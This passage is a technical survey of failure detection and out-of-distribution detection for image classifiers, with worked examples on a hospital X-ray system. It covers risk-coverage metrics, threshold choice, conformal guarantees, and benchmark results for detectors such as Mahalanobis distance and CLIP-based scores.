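How much harm this does depends on the threshold. Researchers often set the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions and report the share of errors it also accepts. On CIFAR-10, mixup improved this figure for all four networks that Zhu and colleagues tested, from 45.0% to 41.2% in the case above, even though it lowered their AUROC. Mixup evidently worsened the ranking among the most confident predictions and slightly improved it among the least confident. A hospital that meant to reject only a few predictions might therefore prefer the network trained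 with mixup, despite its lower AUROC.

Temperature scaling, which recalibrates a network after training, is much less disruptive. It divides every logit by a constant T, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax. With two classes, this cannot change the order of the scores, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by T preserves their order. With three or more classes, the order can change slightly. For example, logits of 10, 8 and 0 give a maximum softmax probability of 0.881, and logits of 3, 0 and 0 give 0.909. With T = 2, the probabilities become 0.727 and 0.691, which reverses the order of the two inputs.

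Such exchanges usually have little combined effect on failure detection with maximum softmax probability. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling made failure detection slightly worse when they chose the temperature on validation data. Even when they chose the best temperature for the test set itself, the improvement was negligible.

Scores that use all the probabilities can gain more from temperature scaling. Dadalto and colleagues applied it to a network for the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset whose calibration error was 41 percentage points. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the share of errors that DOCTOR accepted fell from 76.0% to 55.4%. For their own method, Rel-U, the share rose from 51.7% to 53.0%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the networks were already well calibrated, the share changed by five points or less for both methods. Temperature scaling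 is therefore worth trying with a badly calibrated network, but someone has to check the ranking afterward, since a lower calibration error does not mean that detection has improved.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) extends Zhu and colleagues' warning to many OOD detection methods, which also lower the confidence of correct predictions on familiar data. Zhu and colleagues propose training toward "flat minima", settings of the network's weights where small changes barely affect its performance. If a slight change to the weights would make a correct prediction wrong, that prediction had little margin. In their experiments, combining two such training techniques lowered confidence on errors while mostly preserving it on correct predictions, which improved both failure detection and calibration.

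### Coverage and two kinds of risk

AUROC measures the ranking, but a hospital also wants to know how many wrong predictions the system will accept. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays with 50 errors, the system accepted 900 predictions, 10 of them wrong. Its coverage was 90% and its selective risk was 10/900, or 1.1%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) adds the generalized risk, which is the number of silent failures divided by all cases, including rejected ones. In this example it is 10/1,000, or 1.0%.

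In symbols, with Y_f = 1 for a failure, g(x) for the confidence score and τ for the threshold,

coverage = P(g(x) ≥ τ),

selective risk = P(Y_f = 1 | g(x) ≥ τ),

generalized risk = P(Y_f = 1 and g(x) ≥ τ) = selective risk × coverage.

Selective risk is the right figure for a patient whose result the system has accepted, while generalized risk suits a patient who has not yet had the X-ray, because the system may still refer that patient to a radiologist. The two figures are close when coverage is high but far apart when it is low. If the system accepted 100 of the 1,000 predictions and 5 of those were wrong, the selective risk would be 5%, but only 0.5% of all patients would receive a wrong answer that nobody checked.

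### Averaging over all thresholds

A researcher comparing confidence scores usually has no particular threshold in mind. Failure AUROC covers all thresholds but does not measure how often the classifier is wrong, which matters because some methods change the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method could raise its AUROC by causing extra errors that are easy to detect. ConfidNet had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the average softmax confidence from Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-100, however, ConfidNet's classifier was right on 73.3% of images and the dropout network on 75.5%, and this difference in accuracy outweighed ConfidNet's better ranking.

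Jaeger and colleagues reached that conclusion using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which they recommended in 2022 as the main metric for failure detection. AURC is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. On CIFAR-100, it was 6.7% for dropout and 7.3% for ConfidNet.

Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, recommended replacing it with the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which averages the generalized risk. A list of ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, can show the difference. Two of the predictions are wrong. One detector puts the errors at ranks 3 and 10, and another puts them at ranks 6 and 7.

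| Predictions accepted | Selective risk, errors at 3 and 10 | Selective risk, errors at 6 and 7 | Generalized risk, errors at 3 and 10 | Generalized risk, errors at 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 10% | 20% |
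| 8 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 10% | 20% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20% | 20% |

There are 16 ways to pair an error with a correct prediction. With errors at ranks 3 and 10, two correct predictions rank above the error at rank 3 and eight above the error at rank 10, so 10 of the 16 pairs are in the right order. With errors at ranks 6 and 7, five correct predictions rank above each error, which again makes 10. The failure AUROC is 0.625 in both cases.

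AUGRC is also the same for both rankings. Generalized risk is 0 when the system accepts nothing, so the curve can start there. Joining the points with straight lines and taking the area underneath (the trapezoid rule) gives 0.08, or 8%, for both. But AURC, averaged over the ten coverages in the table, is about 15.3% when the errors are at ranks 3 and 10 and 11.2% when they are at ranks 6 and 7.

The gap comes from dividing by the number of accepted predictions. Moving an error up from rank k + 1 to rank k adds 1/k to the sum of the selective risks, so a step near the top of the list changes the sum far more than one near the bottom. Moving one error from rank 6 to rank 3 adds 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3, or 0.78. Moving the other error from rank 7 to rank 10 subtracts only 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9, or 0.38. In AUGRC every step has equal weight, so the two three-step moves cancel.

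The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 predictions, moving an error from rank 100 to rank 1 raises AURC more than seven times as much as moving one from the bottom of the list to the middle.

Weighting confident errors heavily makes sense for a system that accepts only the top few percent of its predictions. A stricter threshold removes these errors last, so such a system needs to have none of them. But most systems are meant to accept far more predictions, and the most confident errors may not be real errors. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence scores on CIFAR-10 and found that one had the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, yet the worse AURC. Four of its 446 failures caused the large peaks in its selective-risk curve, and those four images were ambiguous or mislabeled. A few such images can therefore determine which method has the better AURC.

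AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)².

For the ten predictions, the AUGRC is 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. This is the probability that a randomly drawn case is a silent failure when the confidence of another randomly drawn case serves as the threshold. The term ½ (1 − acc)² remains even with a perfect ranking, because a low enough threshold still lets errors through.

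The formula shows how classifier accuracy trades off against detector quality. A classifier with 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 85% has an AUGRC of 1.9%. A classifier with 80% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 90% has an AUGRC of 3.6%, so even with a better detector, it lets through almost twice as many silent failures on average.

The choice of metric often changes which methods appear best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by AURC and by AUGRC, and the two metrics gave a different top three on five of the six. Each metric's ranking was stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance in the test data is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The differences between the top methods may still be small, and Traub and colleagues advise against choosing a method for use by its rank alone. They also suggest computing AUGRC over only part of the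 curve when an application rules out some levels of risk or coverage. Both metrics are averages over many thresholds, so neither can be used to predict how a method will perform at a particular one.

### Rounding and ties

Any of these metrics can be wrong if rounding makes the highest confidence scores equal. Standard 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a probability within half that distance of 1 rounds to exactly 1. This happens once the top logit leads the others by about 17. The required lead is about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, which some researchers use to save disk space, and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

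Rounding affects accurate networks most because their largest logit exceeds the others by the widest margin. Jaeger and colleagues found that the vision transformer that lost nine points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 in 32-bit arithmetic had an AUROC of 69% in 16-bit arithmetic, where 92% of its scores were rounded to 1. On photographs of house numbers, the AUROC of the same type of network fell from 88% in 64-bit arithmetic to 84% in 32-bit and 69% in 16-bit. A less accurate convolutional network lost almost nothing between 64 and 32 bits. A comparison that ignores rounding could therefore understate how well softmax confidence works on the networks that people most want to use. The remedy is to convert the logits to 64-bit numbers, or divide them by a temperature, before applying softmax.

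AURC also depends on how software handles tied scores. Jaeger and colleagues examined two published programs for computing it. One treated tied predictions as if they had an order, which added random noise. The other let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage a method could reach, which favored methods with many ties at the top. These differences alone may make AURC figures from different papers incomparable.

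### Choosing a threshold on labeled cases

A good ranking only means that a good threshold exists. To find it, a developer runs the system on held-out cases, sorts them by confidence, and tries a threshold at each position in the list. The best threshold depends on the goal.

A developer who wants a certain coverage can set the threshold without labels. To accept 90% of cases, the developer sets it at the score that 10% of the held-out cases fall below. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. On two-class tasks, each method fully reached its target coverage only about 40% to 57% of the time, as expected, because an estimate from a sample is about as likely to be slightly low as slightly high. Large shortfalls were rare. On tasks with more classes, four methods never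 missed the target by more than two percentage points.

To measure how much rejecting cases reduces error, Pugnana and colleagues divided each system's error rate by that of a system that always predicts the most common class. For maximum softmax probability on tasks with more than two classes, this ratio averaged 0.197 at 99% coverage and 0.127 at 70%, so rejecting almost a third of cases reduced the relative error by only about a third. An ensemble did slightly better and ranked first at every coverage level, but at least seven other methods were always statistically indistinguishable from it.

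A single threshold can also accept a much smaller share of one class than of another. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods left the rarer class with less than half the share of accepted cases that it had of all cases. In medicine the rarer class is usually the disease. A hospital may want doubtful cases of it sent to a doctor, but the resulting low selective risk comes mostly from healthy patients and is weak evidence of how well the model recognizes the disease. Two methods designed for imbalanced data avoided the problem. Overall selective risk would not have revealed it, so a developer should compute selective risk for each class separately.

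If the goal is to balance missed errors against false alarms, the developer needs labels and a formula for the balance. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied this choice for runtime monitors, components that check a model during use and can reject its predictions. They began with the F1 score, a common way of combining precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

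In 116 of 864 runs, the threshold with the best F1 score rejected every test image. This can happen when most of the tuning cases are errors. If 80% are errors, rejecting everything has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.89. A monitor that catches 80% of the errors and accepts 80% of the correct predictions is far more useful, but its F1 score is only 0.86.

Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. Repeating examples from the smaller group until the two groups were roughly balanced led to stricter monitors that missed fewer errors. Replacing F1 with the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts led to fewer false alarms. This geometric mean is 0 for a monitor that rejects everything. Neither remedy accounts for how much harm errors and rejections cause. A developer who knows this can instead choose the cutoff with the least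 total harm.

### Why a threshold drifts

A harder problem is that the held-out cases may not resemble those that arrive later. Dang and colleagues measured how much this matters using 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image datasets, two networks and four confidence scores. They exposed each monitor to nine threats: three sets of images from unknown classes, three covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three kinds of adversarial attack. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets of images: ordinary images alone, and ordinary images combined with examples of that threat, the other eight threats, or all nine.

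Thresholds tuned with examples of the actual threat alone worked best. But a developer who had such examples would normally train the classifier on them, and a monitor is partly meant to catch threats that nobody foresaw. When the goal was to maximize the geometric mean, tuning on ordinary images alone gave better results than tuning on ordinary images plus the other eight threats. Dang and colleagues suggest that very different threats spread the scores of both errors and correct predictions so widely that the best cutoff for the mixture suits none of them. Their statistical tests compare how consistently one approach beat another, not by how much, so it is less certain how much worse thresholds perform on unforeseen threats than that they perform worse.

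A fixed threshold can become unsafe even if the detector performs as well as before. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, the system accepts 20% of errors and about 94% of correct predictions. Suppose a new scanner raises the classifier's error rate from 5% to 20%, while those two percentages stay the same. The system now accepts 40 of 200 errors and about 750 of 800 correct predictions, so the selective risk rises from 1.1% to 5.1%.

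In practice the detector usually gets worse too, because some unfamiliar inputs receive high confidence. Pugnana and colleagues fed their systems images made of random pixels, which a system should always reject. No method rejected all of them on all 20 image datasets. The best method, an ensemble, accepted 22% on average. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all of the noise. The thresholds had worked as intended on ordinary test images.

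### Guarantees and what they assume

If a threshold results in 10 errors among 900 accepted cases, the measured selective risk is 1.1%. The true risk could be higher, because the low error count may be due to chance. With 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the true risk is below about 1.9%. A hospital that needs to keep the risk below 1.5% would have to raise the threshold or label more cases.

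Selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv, automates this reasoning. The user specifies a maximum selective risk r and a tolerated chance δ that the guarantee will fail. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm computes an upper limit on the true risk from the number of errors among the accepted cases. It then picks the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose limit is at most r. The limits have to be slightly higher than they would be for a single test, because trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance.

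Jaeger and colleagues tested SGR with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, setting the maximum risk at 15%. The guarantee held on ordinary test images. As they corrupted the images more heavily, the actual risk exceeded the limit, and thresholds set with a larger δ failed at milder corruption. A smaller δ gives some protection, but only because it makes the threshold stricter, and the method provides no way to calculate how much stricter it must be for a given corruption.

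Pugnana and colleagues found problems even without a shift. They set δ to 0.001, so that the guarantee should fail only once in 1,000 attempts, and tried four limits on the risk. The least strict was the error rate of always predicting the most common class, and the strictest was a tenth of that. At the looser limits, SGR worked well. At the strictest, the average error rate was about a third of the limit for the best methods but almost three times the limit for the worst. Failures this frequent should not occur if the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. The cause may be how the software behaves when no threshold satisfies the limit. At the strictest limit, even the method with the highest coverage accepted only 56% of cases on average.

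Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than rejecting an input. The simplest version scores the model's error on each case in a labeled calibration set, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. For a new X-ray, the set includes every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

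If q is 0.9, probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 give a set with one label, since only 0.936 is above 0.1. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 give a set with two labels, and the hospital can refer such a case to a radiologist.

If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable, its value is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The value therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q, in which case the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets.

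The 90% guarantee applies to all cases together, so the error rate among cases with a single label can be higher than 10%. If 70% of X-rays receive a single label and all the misses fall among them, 10 in every 70 of those labels are wrong, a selective risk of 14%. To limit silent failures, a developer has to calibrate for them directly, and researchers have combined conformal methods with rejection for this purpose. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky set may get less than 90% coverage for as long as it uses that set.

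The requirement that cases be exchangeable is the more serious limitation. Independent cases from one unchanging distribution meet it, but cases from before and after a change of scanner do not, nor does a tuberculosis X-ray when the calibration cases all show other conditions. Tuberculosis is also not one of the model's three labels, so no set of those labels could contain the right answer.

Weighting the calibration cases can relax the assumption when developers know how the inputs have changed. If portable scanners produced 10% of the calibration images but produce 50% of the images at a new hospital, each portable image receives a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each of the others a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted calibration set then has the same mix of images as the new hospital. Weighting reduces precision, because 1,000 calibration cases weighted this way carry only about as much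 information as 360 unweighted ones. The method also requires that the correct label for a given image has not changed, and that the calibration set contains some images of every kind that can occur.

Another approach assumes nothing about the inputs but requires feedback. After each case, the system adjusts its threshold according to

τ_new = τ_old + γ (e − α),

where e is 1 if the case was a silent failure and 0 otherwise, α is the target for the generalized risk, and γ sets the size of the steps. A silent failure raises the threshold and every other case lowers it slightly. Once the threshold passes 1, the system rejects everything and no further silent failures can occur, so the threshold can never go much higher. This limits how many silent failures there can be in total. With α = 0.01, γ = 0.01 and a starting threshold of 0.9, there can be at most 21 in the first 1,000 cases and 111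 in the first 10,000, whatever inputs arrive.

The system needs prompt feedback on whether each accepted prediction was wrong, but silent failures are errors that nobody has noticed. A hospital could have radiologists check a random sample of accepted cases, but the threshold would then adapt more slowly. D3M, the 2025 monitor that tracks disagreement among alternative models, does not need this feedback. A hospital could use it to decide when to stop relying on an old threshold, but would still need new labeled cases to set the next one.

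### The rule of three

Testing for very rare failures takes a great many cases. If the true rate of silent failures is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%. For small p, that means

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p.

Under the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without a silent failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures are rarer than one in 1,000. Showing that they are rarer than one in a million takes about three million cases, or about 4.7 million if one silent failure occurs during testing.

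A hospital that took 100,000 chest X-rays a year would need 30 years to collect three million, and someone would have to establish the ground truth for each. A camera on a car records three million frames in about 28 hours, but neighboring frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent samples. If a new independent scene began every ten seconds, three million scenes would take almost a year of continuous driving. The result would also apply only to the model, threshold and conditions in the test, so retraining the model would mean repeating the test.

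Testing the classifier and the detector separately can still take millions of cases. If the classifier is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the detector misses one error in 1,000, one case in a million is a silent failure. By the rule of three, confirming the detector's miss rate takes about 3,000 classifier errors, all of them caught, and collecting that many natural errors takes about three million cases. A tester could produce errors faster by blurring or darkening images, but those errors would come from a different distribution, and the detector might catch them more easily than the ones that occur in use.

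## How out-of-distribution detection works and what limits it

A threshold chosen on labeled cases is reliable only for new cases that resemble them. OOD detection is meant to check each input for that resemblance. A detector gives each input x a score S(x), intended to be high for familiar inputs, and flags x as OOD if the score falls below a cutoff. Developers usually set the cutoff so that 95% of in-distribution test inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples. The share of OOD inputs that also pass is the detector's miss rate, which papers call FPR@95. Here the AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input.

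In a benchmark, the test images that came with the training set count as in-distribution, and images from another dataset count as out-of-distribution (OOD). This makes the boundary between the two look sharper than it is.

### Where the training distribution ends

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) gradually brightened CIFAR-10 test images and measured a classifier's accuracy at each step.

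| Brightness factor | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 37.9% |

It is hard to say at which step the images become OOD. At factor 2 they differ visibly from the training images, but a detector that rejected them all would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one. At factor 4 most predictions are wrong, yet accuracy is still almost four times that of guessing among ten classes. Smaller steps would only add more intermediate cases. Some of the brightest images are so washed out that it is unclear whether they should keep their original labels.

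Defining in-distribution images geometrically, as weighted averages of the training images, does not settle the question either. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even ordinary test images almost never meet this definition, so on a strict reading only the training images themselves are certainly in-distribution. Alternatively, a set of images can be called OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. With a level of 80%, factor 2 is in-distribution and factor 3 is not. This definition is clear, but it depends on the model and applies only to sets of images, so it cannot classify one patient's X-ray.

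New-class shift is easier to define, because an image of a dinosaur is outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. Even then, someone has to decide which differences matter. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A detector that scores images by the rarity of the breed will therefore rate every dog as more anomalous than any cat, which is useless if the purpose is to detect animals that are neither.

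### Scores from logits and features

The energy score uses the logits z_1 to z_K before softmax turns them into probabilities:

S(x) = T log(exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)),

where T is a temperature, often 1. Suppose a two-class model gives one input logits of 10 and 4 and another input logits of 6 and 0. The gap is 6 in both cases, so the maximum softmax probability is 1/(1 + e^−6), or about 0.9975, for both. With T = 1, the energy scores are about 10.0 and 6.0. A cutoff of 8 would accept the first input and reject the second, which no cutoff on the softmax probability could do.

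The overall level of the logits is useful if unfamiliar inputs activate the network's features weakly, as Pearce and colleagues observed, but how much it helps depends on the network. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares how well published methods distinguish ImageNet images from those in four other collections. Among methods that need training or fine-tuning, energy had an average AUROC of 91.5% and maximum softmax probability 81.6%. Among methods that use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, without further training, energy reached 79.6% and a score based on softmax reached 90.8%.

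Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of each training class. If h is the input's feature vector, μ_c the average feature vector of class c, and Σ the covariance of the features around their class averages, the score is

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives deviations less weight in directions where training features vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1. An input 3 units from the class average along the first feature has a squared distance of 9/9 = 1, while an input 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 9/1 = 9 and so looks much more unusual.

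This score treats every class as an elliptical cloud of the same shape. A common variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data, which gives less weight to directions in which every class varies alike. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that the variant improved detection in most settings, especially for networks pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

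Nearest-neighbor detectors make no assumption about shape. They use

S(x) = −‖h − h_(k)‖,

where h_(k) is the k-th closest training example in feature space. Choosing k above 1 keeps a single odd training example from making its surroundings look familiar. The price is that the system has to store the training features and search them for each new input.

### Why likelihood is a poor guide

A generative model learns the distribution of its training inputs without labels. Its likelihood p(x) can be used to flag improbable inputs as OOD, but this score sometimes ranks OOD inputs as more probable than familiar ones. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for the likelihood of a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. With CIFAR-10 as the training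 distribution and photographs of house numbers as OOD, the AUROC was 9.1%, meaning that the house number received the higher likelihood in about 91% of pairs of one image from each dataset. Reversing the score would fix this case but would worsen detection with celebrity faces as the training distribution and CIFAR-10 as OOD, where the unreversed score had an AUROC of 81.4%.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to Bayes' rule. The probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a generative model estimates only the denominator. In their simplest example, in-distribution inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the training data gives the highest likelihood to numbers near 0. Its AUROC is only about 85.5%, because it gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although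 −2 is far more likely to be in-distribution. A terrible model with its mean at a large negative number gives lower likelihood to higher numbers, and its AUROC is about 92.1%. But the best score depends on OOD data that nobody has. If the OOD inputs were centered on −2 instead, the terrible model's AUROC would be about 7.9%.

Some researchers test for typicality instead of likelihood, but they still have to choose which quantity to test, and that choice can change the result. In a normal distribution with many dimensions, the most probable point is the center, but almost no samples fall near it. With 10,000 independent dimensions of mean 0 and variance 1, nearly all samples lie about 100 units from the center. A typicality test based on this distance would flag the center, but a test based on the average of the 10,000 coordinates would not, because that average is 0 at the center and close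 to 0 for nearly all samples.

### Training with sample outliers

Outlier exposure gives the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. The network minimizes

average of L(f(x), y) over training data + α × average of L(f(x′), uniform) over outliers,

where L is the usual classification loss. The second term pushes the network to give all K classes equal probability on the outliers, and α sets the strength of the push. Ordinary training has no such term.

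The benefit of training with outliers depends on whether they resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from another photo collection. Detection improved on most new-class benchmarks but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. Accuracy on covariate-shifted images also fell by more than 10%, presumably because the network had learned to assign low confidence to anything unusual.

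Another approach is to add an explicit "unknown" class. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Many detectors that leave the classifier unchanged also use OOD examples to choose their settings. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tests a series of increasingly elaborate detectors of this kind on an OOD dataset not used to fit them. The more elaborate detectors scored higher on the OOD datasets used for fitting, but not on the held-out one. The usual safeguard, testing on new images from the same OOD dataset, would not have revealed this, because a detector can learn to recognize that specific dataset. Tuning a single constant on a benchmark's official validation data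 did not inflate scores in this way.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Most of these scores use a classifier trained only on its own classes. Li and colleagues argue that no formula applied to such a network can reliably detect OOD inputs. They reason that a classifier learns the features that separate its classes and need not learn others, so an unfamiliar object may produce the same features as a familiar one.

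In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks classified about 95% of test images correctly. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Telling airplanes, cats and trucks apart had not required the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs.

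Larger networks learn richer features, so Li and colleagues measured how much information was still missing from four ImageNet classifiers. For each one, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates in-distribution features from OOD features. They trained it on labeled examples of both, which a real detector doesn't have. The oracle still made many errors on held-out images from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because the oracle was limited to flat boundaries, and a curved boundary might separate the two groups better.

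The next premise is that even when the features contain the relevant difference, a detector cannot identify which feature directions contain it. A distance combines hundreds of directions, and only a few may distinguish a given kind of OOD input. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the combined in-distribution and OOD features varied most, then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made the same network worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist, a nature photography collection.

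The last premise concerns scores based on the output, which measure how unsure the model is about which label applies, not how likely the input is to come from another distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects from different classes, so a good model should be unsure about them even though they are in-distribution. The AUROC for telling such photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Pictures of striped patterns produced the opposite error, receiving as much confidence as ordinary ImageNet images. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, maximum softmax probability had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

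Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles and other measures of epistemic uncertainty. They reason that with unlimited training data, uncertainty about a model's parameters would disappear, but OOD inputs would still exist. When they trained a single layer on top of fixed features, detection got worse as the training set grew. This result may not hold for whole networks. Enough data can determine the parameters of a single layer, but many different large networks can make the same predictions throughout the training distribution and different predictions outside it.

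### What pretrained features change

The features needed to detect an out-of-distribution input may be missing, but this is not always the case. Inputs far from the training data usually differ from it in so many ways that the features capture some of the differences. A network pretrained on a large, varied dataset may also have learned to distinguish cats from dogs before it was trained to recognize only cats.

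Barkley and colleagues tested this with DINOv3, a family of vision networks that learn from unlabeled images. They left the networks unchanged and fitted a Mahalanobis score with one average for all the training data, so the detector used no class labels. The table shows the detector's AUROC for three network sizes. SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of near-OOD images, whose classes resemble ImageNet's.

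| Training data and OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| 200 ImageNet classes and SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| 200 ImageNet classes and NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |

Images of house numbers were easy to detect even with the small network, while near-OOD detection improved greatly with network size. Using a more complicated detector based on diffusion mattered less as the networks grew. On the two ImageNet comparisons, its average AUROC differed from the simple detector's by 9.3 percentage points with the small network and by 0.5 with the large one. Language models showed a similar trend. On a benchmark of requests to a digital assistant, the AUROC for detecting unsupported requests rose from 79.1% with the older model BERT to 90.3% with Qwen3-4B.

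These results weaken the first premise of Li and colleagues, though they anticipated part of the objection. The largest network in their scaling experiment was a predecessor of DINOv3, and even with that network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5% and the best practical detector performed well below the oracle. They also found that performance improved sharply in networks whose pretraining data included the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. A class that is missing from the classifier's training data can still appear in the data used to pretrain the underlying network, so benchmarks made of common objects may overstate how well the same network would detect something absent from both.

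Vision-language models such as CLIP offer another way to supply the missing information. A developer can describe the known classes in words and compare an image with each description. The method NegLabel adds thousands of "negative" words unrelated to those classes. If s_j is the similarity between the image and word j, the score is the share of softmax probability that goes to the known classes:

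S(x) = (sum of exp(s_j/T) over known classes) / (sum of exp(s_j/T) over known classes and negative words).

The softmax denominator now contains something like the "none of these" term that ordinary softmax lacks. Hu and colleagues argue that words still represent images imperfectly, because CLIP places text and images in somewhat different regions of its feature space. Their method starts with the word-based representations and adjusts them using unlabeled images seen during use. MCM, the simplest method in the comparison, applies softmax only to the known classes.

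| Method, with ImageNet as training data | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD miss rate | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 79.0% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 69.5% | 94.9% | 23.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | 85.8% | 52.9% | 97.7% | 13.2% |

Progress has been large, but the best of these methods still misses more than half of near-OOD images when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. This method also learns from the OOD inputs it receives, so its benchmark result may not reflect how it would handle the first tuberculosis X-ray after months of ordinary ones.

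Near-OOD detection can be harder still. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set and tests 21 detectors on eight strong networks, including the 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3. Every combination of detector and network missed at least 64.4% of the OOD images. The network that did best on other OOD datasets, with an average miss rate of 21.2%, missed 65.0% here.

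### Specialized images and unstable rankings

Pretraining helps least on images unlike those on the internet, as medical and industrial images often are. *SABRE* (2026) compares detectors that use CLIP features on everyday photographs and on tissue images. On tissue, the detectors based on confidence or on matching images to words did worse than chance, tending to rate familiar tissue as more unusual than outliers. Mahalanobis distance and another density-based detector remained reliable. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million industrial images, also finds that CLIP-based detectors generally do worse than specialized ones.

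Fine-tuning on the specialized images does not necessarily solve this. According to *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), a network fine-tuned on a single domain tends to lose the features that distinguish that domain from others. An X-ray classifier might lose the features that identify an image as an X-ray, since every training image was one. One pretrained network still missed 38.9% of images from other domains after fine-tuning. CLIP without fine-tuning keeps those features but has trouble detecting new classes inside a narrow domain, because it never learned the fine distinctions there. A hospital would want to detect both a misdirected photograph and an unknown disease, and may need a different detector for each.

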